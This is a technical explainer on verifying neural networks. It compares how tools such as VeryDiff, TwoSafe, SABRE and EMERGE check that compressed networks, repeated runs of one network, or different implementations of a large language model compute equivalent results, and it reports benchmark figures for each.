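| MILPEquiv | 16 / 3 | not fully tested |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou received merged networks with a VNN-LIB query, so their rows show how well the reduction works with strong general-purpose verifiers. On ACAS Xu it works fairly well. α,β-CROWN settled 271 of the 306 queries and VeryDiff 303. On digits, α,β-CROWN proved half as many as VeryDiff but found nearly twice as many counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues suspect that its attack methods, which search for bad inputs directly, explain the second result.

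All tools ran on a single processor thread. This compares the methods fairly, but α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics processor, so the gap in running time should be smaller for users who have one.

The team also ran VeryDiff with tracking switched off, so that it subtracted one network's zonotope from the other's. On the digit networks, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23. On ACAS Xu it fell only from 150 to 149, and the version without tracking was usually slightly faster. The number of inputs probably explains the difference. VeryDiff refines its bounds by cutting the input box, which works well with ACAS Xu's five inputs and badly with the digit networks' 784.

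### Classifiers and confidence

For top-1 equivalence, tracking differences made VeryDiff slightly worse. On one set of digit queries, proofs fell from 895 to 885 and counterexamples from 74 to 53, because computing the extra zonotope took time and helped little.

For example, suppose tracking proves that the lead of class A over class B changes by at most 0.1 between the networks. If N1 ranks A first, A's lead over B is at least 0 in N1 but could be as low as −0.1 in N2, so N2 may still rank B above A. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, whatever kind of bounds a tool uses.

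They therefore propose a weaker requirement, under which N2 must pick the same class as N1 only where N1's softmax confidence reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the logit of N1's top class exceeds every other logit by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If that gap changes by at most 0.1 in N2, it is still at least about 2.1, so N2 picks the same class.

With more than two classes, the condition on the leads also admits some inputs on which the network is less confident. If one of five classes leads each of the others by exactly ln 9, its confidence is 9/(9 + 4), or about 69%. Proofs remain valid because they cover more inputs than necessary, but the extra inputs can produce false counterexamples.

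VeryDiff's best-known result, a median speedup of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, is for this confidence-based property. The tested networks classify jets of particles for the Large Hadron Collider, where a classifier must be small enough to keep up with the stream of data. They have 16 inputs, five classes and two or four hidden layers. The team removed 10% to 50% of the neurons, retrained the networks briefly, and wrote 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute time limit.

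VeryDiff found genuine counterexamples for 1,427 of the queries. This number is less surprising given that 17 of the 40 compressed networks had dropped below 57% accuracy, from about 75% before pruning. Of the remaining queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. α,β-CROWN couldn't take the conditions on the scores directly, so it again received a merged network, this time with an extra layer of 25 outputs.

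The median speedup of 324.5 covers only the queries that both tools solved, of which there were at most 18. Tracking explains only part of VeryDiff's advantage, since VeryDiff still proved 73 of the queries without it, four times as many as α,β-CROWN. Tracking mainly reduced the running time, by a factor of up to 677 on queries with a 99% threshold. On one query with a 90% threshold, VeryDiff found a proof in 300 seconds with tracking, but without it had covered only 19% of the input space after ten minutes.

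Tracking helps less as the threshold approaches 100%, because the property then covers so few inputs that cruder bounds are enough. It also helps less near 50%, where the property turns back into top-1 equivalence. Larger weight changes reduce the benefit too. On networks that classify grains of rice, the median speedup from tracking exceeded 100 when the weights differed by less than 20 in total, and fell as the difference grew. Networks with four hidden layers gained less than those with two, partly because their weights differed more and partly because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues suggest making a network wider rather than deeper if someone plans to check its equivalence.

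VeryDiff is sound over the real numbers but not complete. It cuts the input set only parallel to the axes. If a neuron switches along a diagonal line, it stays undecided in every box the line crosses, however small the boxes become. When the largest gap is clearly below δ, small enough boxes still give a proof, but in borderline cases the tool may never finish. VeryDiff also guarantees nothing about rounding errors, and Teuber and colleagues find the same limitation in the other equivalence checkers available to them.

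### Two runs of one network

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network on nearby inputs. Both runs use the same weights, so W − W′ is 0 in every layer, but the difference between the runs no longer starts at 0.

A tool has to describe the pairs of allowed inputs without losing the link between them. Take two inputs x and y between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1. If they have separate noise terms, the zonotopes allow them to differ by up to 1. If y is x plus a separate perturbation, y can leave the interval and reach 1.1. Athavale and colleagues solve this by giving the inputs a large common part and a small part each:

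x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

The difference is 0.05b − 0.05c, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The team proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that these formulas describe exactly the allowed pairs. The formulas would also be useful in a merged network. Since a, b and c vary independently between −1 and 1, their possible values form a box, and a linear layer can compute x and y from them, so the ReLUs that clipped the second input in the earlier construction are unnecessary.

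If a tool splits the input set [0, 1] at 0.5 for both runs at once, it never checks the pair 0.49 and 0.51. To avoid this, Athavale and colleagues split the noise terms, which produces slightly overlapping pieces that together contain every pair.

Their tool, TwoSafe, uses VeryDiff's method for passing differences through the layers. The 2024 approach with Marabou had handled at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe proved robustness for a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs, which uses sensor data to recognise activities such as walking. The proof took 1.4 seconds for input changes of up to 0.001 and a confidence above 60%. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs took almost two hours at 70% confidence and exceeded the two-hour limit at 60%. Difficulty evidently depends on more than size. The activity network had also been trained with a method that favours small weights, which makes verification easier.

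The team also tried a weaker property that counts a change of class only if the network is confident about both inputs. This suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a human. With this property, the team obtained a proof for the ACAS Xu network at 60% in 6,914 seconds. Like VeryDiff, TwoSafe can return "unknown", because it relies on approximate bounds and may run out of time before its splits make them tight enough.

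#### Splitting on differences

Other tools that compare two runs of one network differ in whether and how they split the problem into cases. RaVeN tracks differences but doesn't split, so it returns a single approximate answer. RABBit (Suresh and colleagues) splits on whether an individual neuron is active. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABRE, which splits on whether the difference between two matching neurons is positive or negative.

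Suppose the difference e before a ReLU lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The difference after the ReLU must lie between 0 and e, so it is 0 when e is 0. RaVeN encloses the possible values between two straight lines, which at e = 0 allow anything from −0.05 to 0.05. Splitting on the sign of e divides the possible values into two triangles, which straight lines can describe exactly. In a tiny example from the paper, splitting an individual neuron left the output difference in [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting a difference reduced the range to [−0.067, 0.15].

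SABRE chooses its next split by estimating how much each candidate would tighten the final bound. The estimate comes from the dual of a linear program, a second optimisation problem whose value bounds that of the first. The dual breaks the bound into a contribution from each neuron, so SABRE can compare candidates without solving a new linear program for each.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. RaVeN ran first, and the other methods tried only the problems it left unresolved. The last column shows the better of two methods that split individual neurons. One of them stands in for RABBit, because RABBit checks a different property.

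| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE added 67 ACAS Xu problems with its rule for selecting splits, but only 44 with random splits.

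On CIFAR-10, SABRE did worse than neuron splitting because of its results on the smallest input changes. When the two inputs differed by at most 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and neuron splitting added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and neuron splitting added 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input changes lead to small differences inside the network, so each split improves the bounds only a little, and that the CIFAR-10 network has many undecided neurons. Equivalence checking could have the same problem, because a lightly compressed network also produces small differences. SABRE would first have to be extended to handle two sets of weights, and nobody has yet measured how it performs there.

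SABRE is incomplete because it splits on the signs of differences, not on whether neurons are active. Once a tool has fixed whether each neuron is active in each run, the network is affine and a linear program gives the exact answer. Fixing the sign of every difference doesn't guarantee this. If the difference e before a ReLU is 0.1, the difference after it can still be anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on whether the neuron is active in each run. SABRE can therefore run out of differences to split and still have no answer. Fukuda and colleagues accept this because difficult problems usually have more differences than the tool can split within the time limit. Combining both kinds of split, which they mention as a possibility, would remove the problem.

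### Rewriting the graphs of large models

The networks in these experiments have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Engineers who run large language models also need to check equivalence, but often between two implementations of the same trained model. For example, they may want to know whether Hugging Face Transformers, which provides reference versions, and vLLM, which is built for speed, compute the same function from the same weights.

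Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, call this implementation equivalence. Their tool, EMERGE, records each program's operations as a graph and tries to show that the two graphs match:

1. It runs both programs on the same input and matches their inputs and weights. If one library stores a weight matrix in transposed form, EMERGE finds the transposition by comparing the numbers.
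2. Where both graphs apply the same operation to matching values, it treats the results as equal.
3. Where different operations produce the same numbers, it proposes a general rule, for example that one library's "linear" operation equals the other's "addmm" with a transposed matrix.
4. It tries to prove the rule with the solver Z3. If Z3 can't handle the operations, EMERGE tests the rule on random inputs.
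5. It applies the accepted rules and repeats these steps until the final outputs match or it reaches its limit.

EMERGE's joint graph merges two values as soon as the tool accepts that they are equal, whereas a combined network keeps both copies of every neuron, even when they are identical. The tool's rules apply to whole matrix operations and often recur in later layers, so it never has to account for which neurons are active. It matched correct implementations from five model families, taking from 11 seconds for a 70-million-parameter GPT-2 model to just under six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

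Some steps of these matches are not proved. EMERGE used 86 rules across the five models, counting repeats, and Z3 proved 64 of them. The other 22, mostly for attention and other operations that combine several steps in one piece of code, passed only random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no tested rule lead to a wrong result, but they acknowledge that one could. The graphs contain only the operations that ran. If a program switches to different code for long texts and the test input is short, the graph omits that code. This is one reason EMERGE missed three of 13 known bugs.

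It found eight new bugs, which developers confirmed. In one, both libraries ignored GPT-2's setting for scaling attention weights when certain fast attention methods were switched on. A bug like this can go unnoticed for a long time because the program doesn't crash and the output still looks like text.

Related tools, including TrainVerify, Entangle, Scalify and Aerify, check that a model still computes the same function after engineers split its work across several processors.

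These methods cannot replace a check of a compressed network. Rewriting rules have to hold for all inputs of the right shape, so they could not prove that N1 equals N2 on [−1, 1], because the two networks differ at −2. The rules also cannot express that N2 and N2′ stay within 0.1 of each other. EMERGE treats numbers as matching if they agree to within about 0.01, so it might treat weights of 2 and 1.995 as the same. It checks the code and assumes the weights are equal, whereas equivalence checking after compression is needed because the weights have changed.
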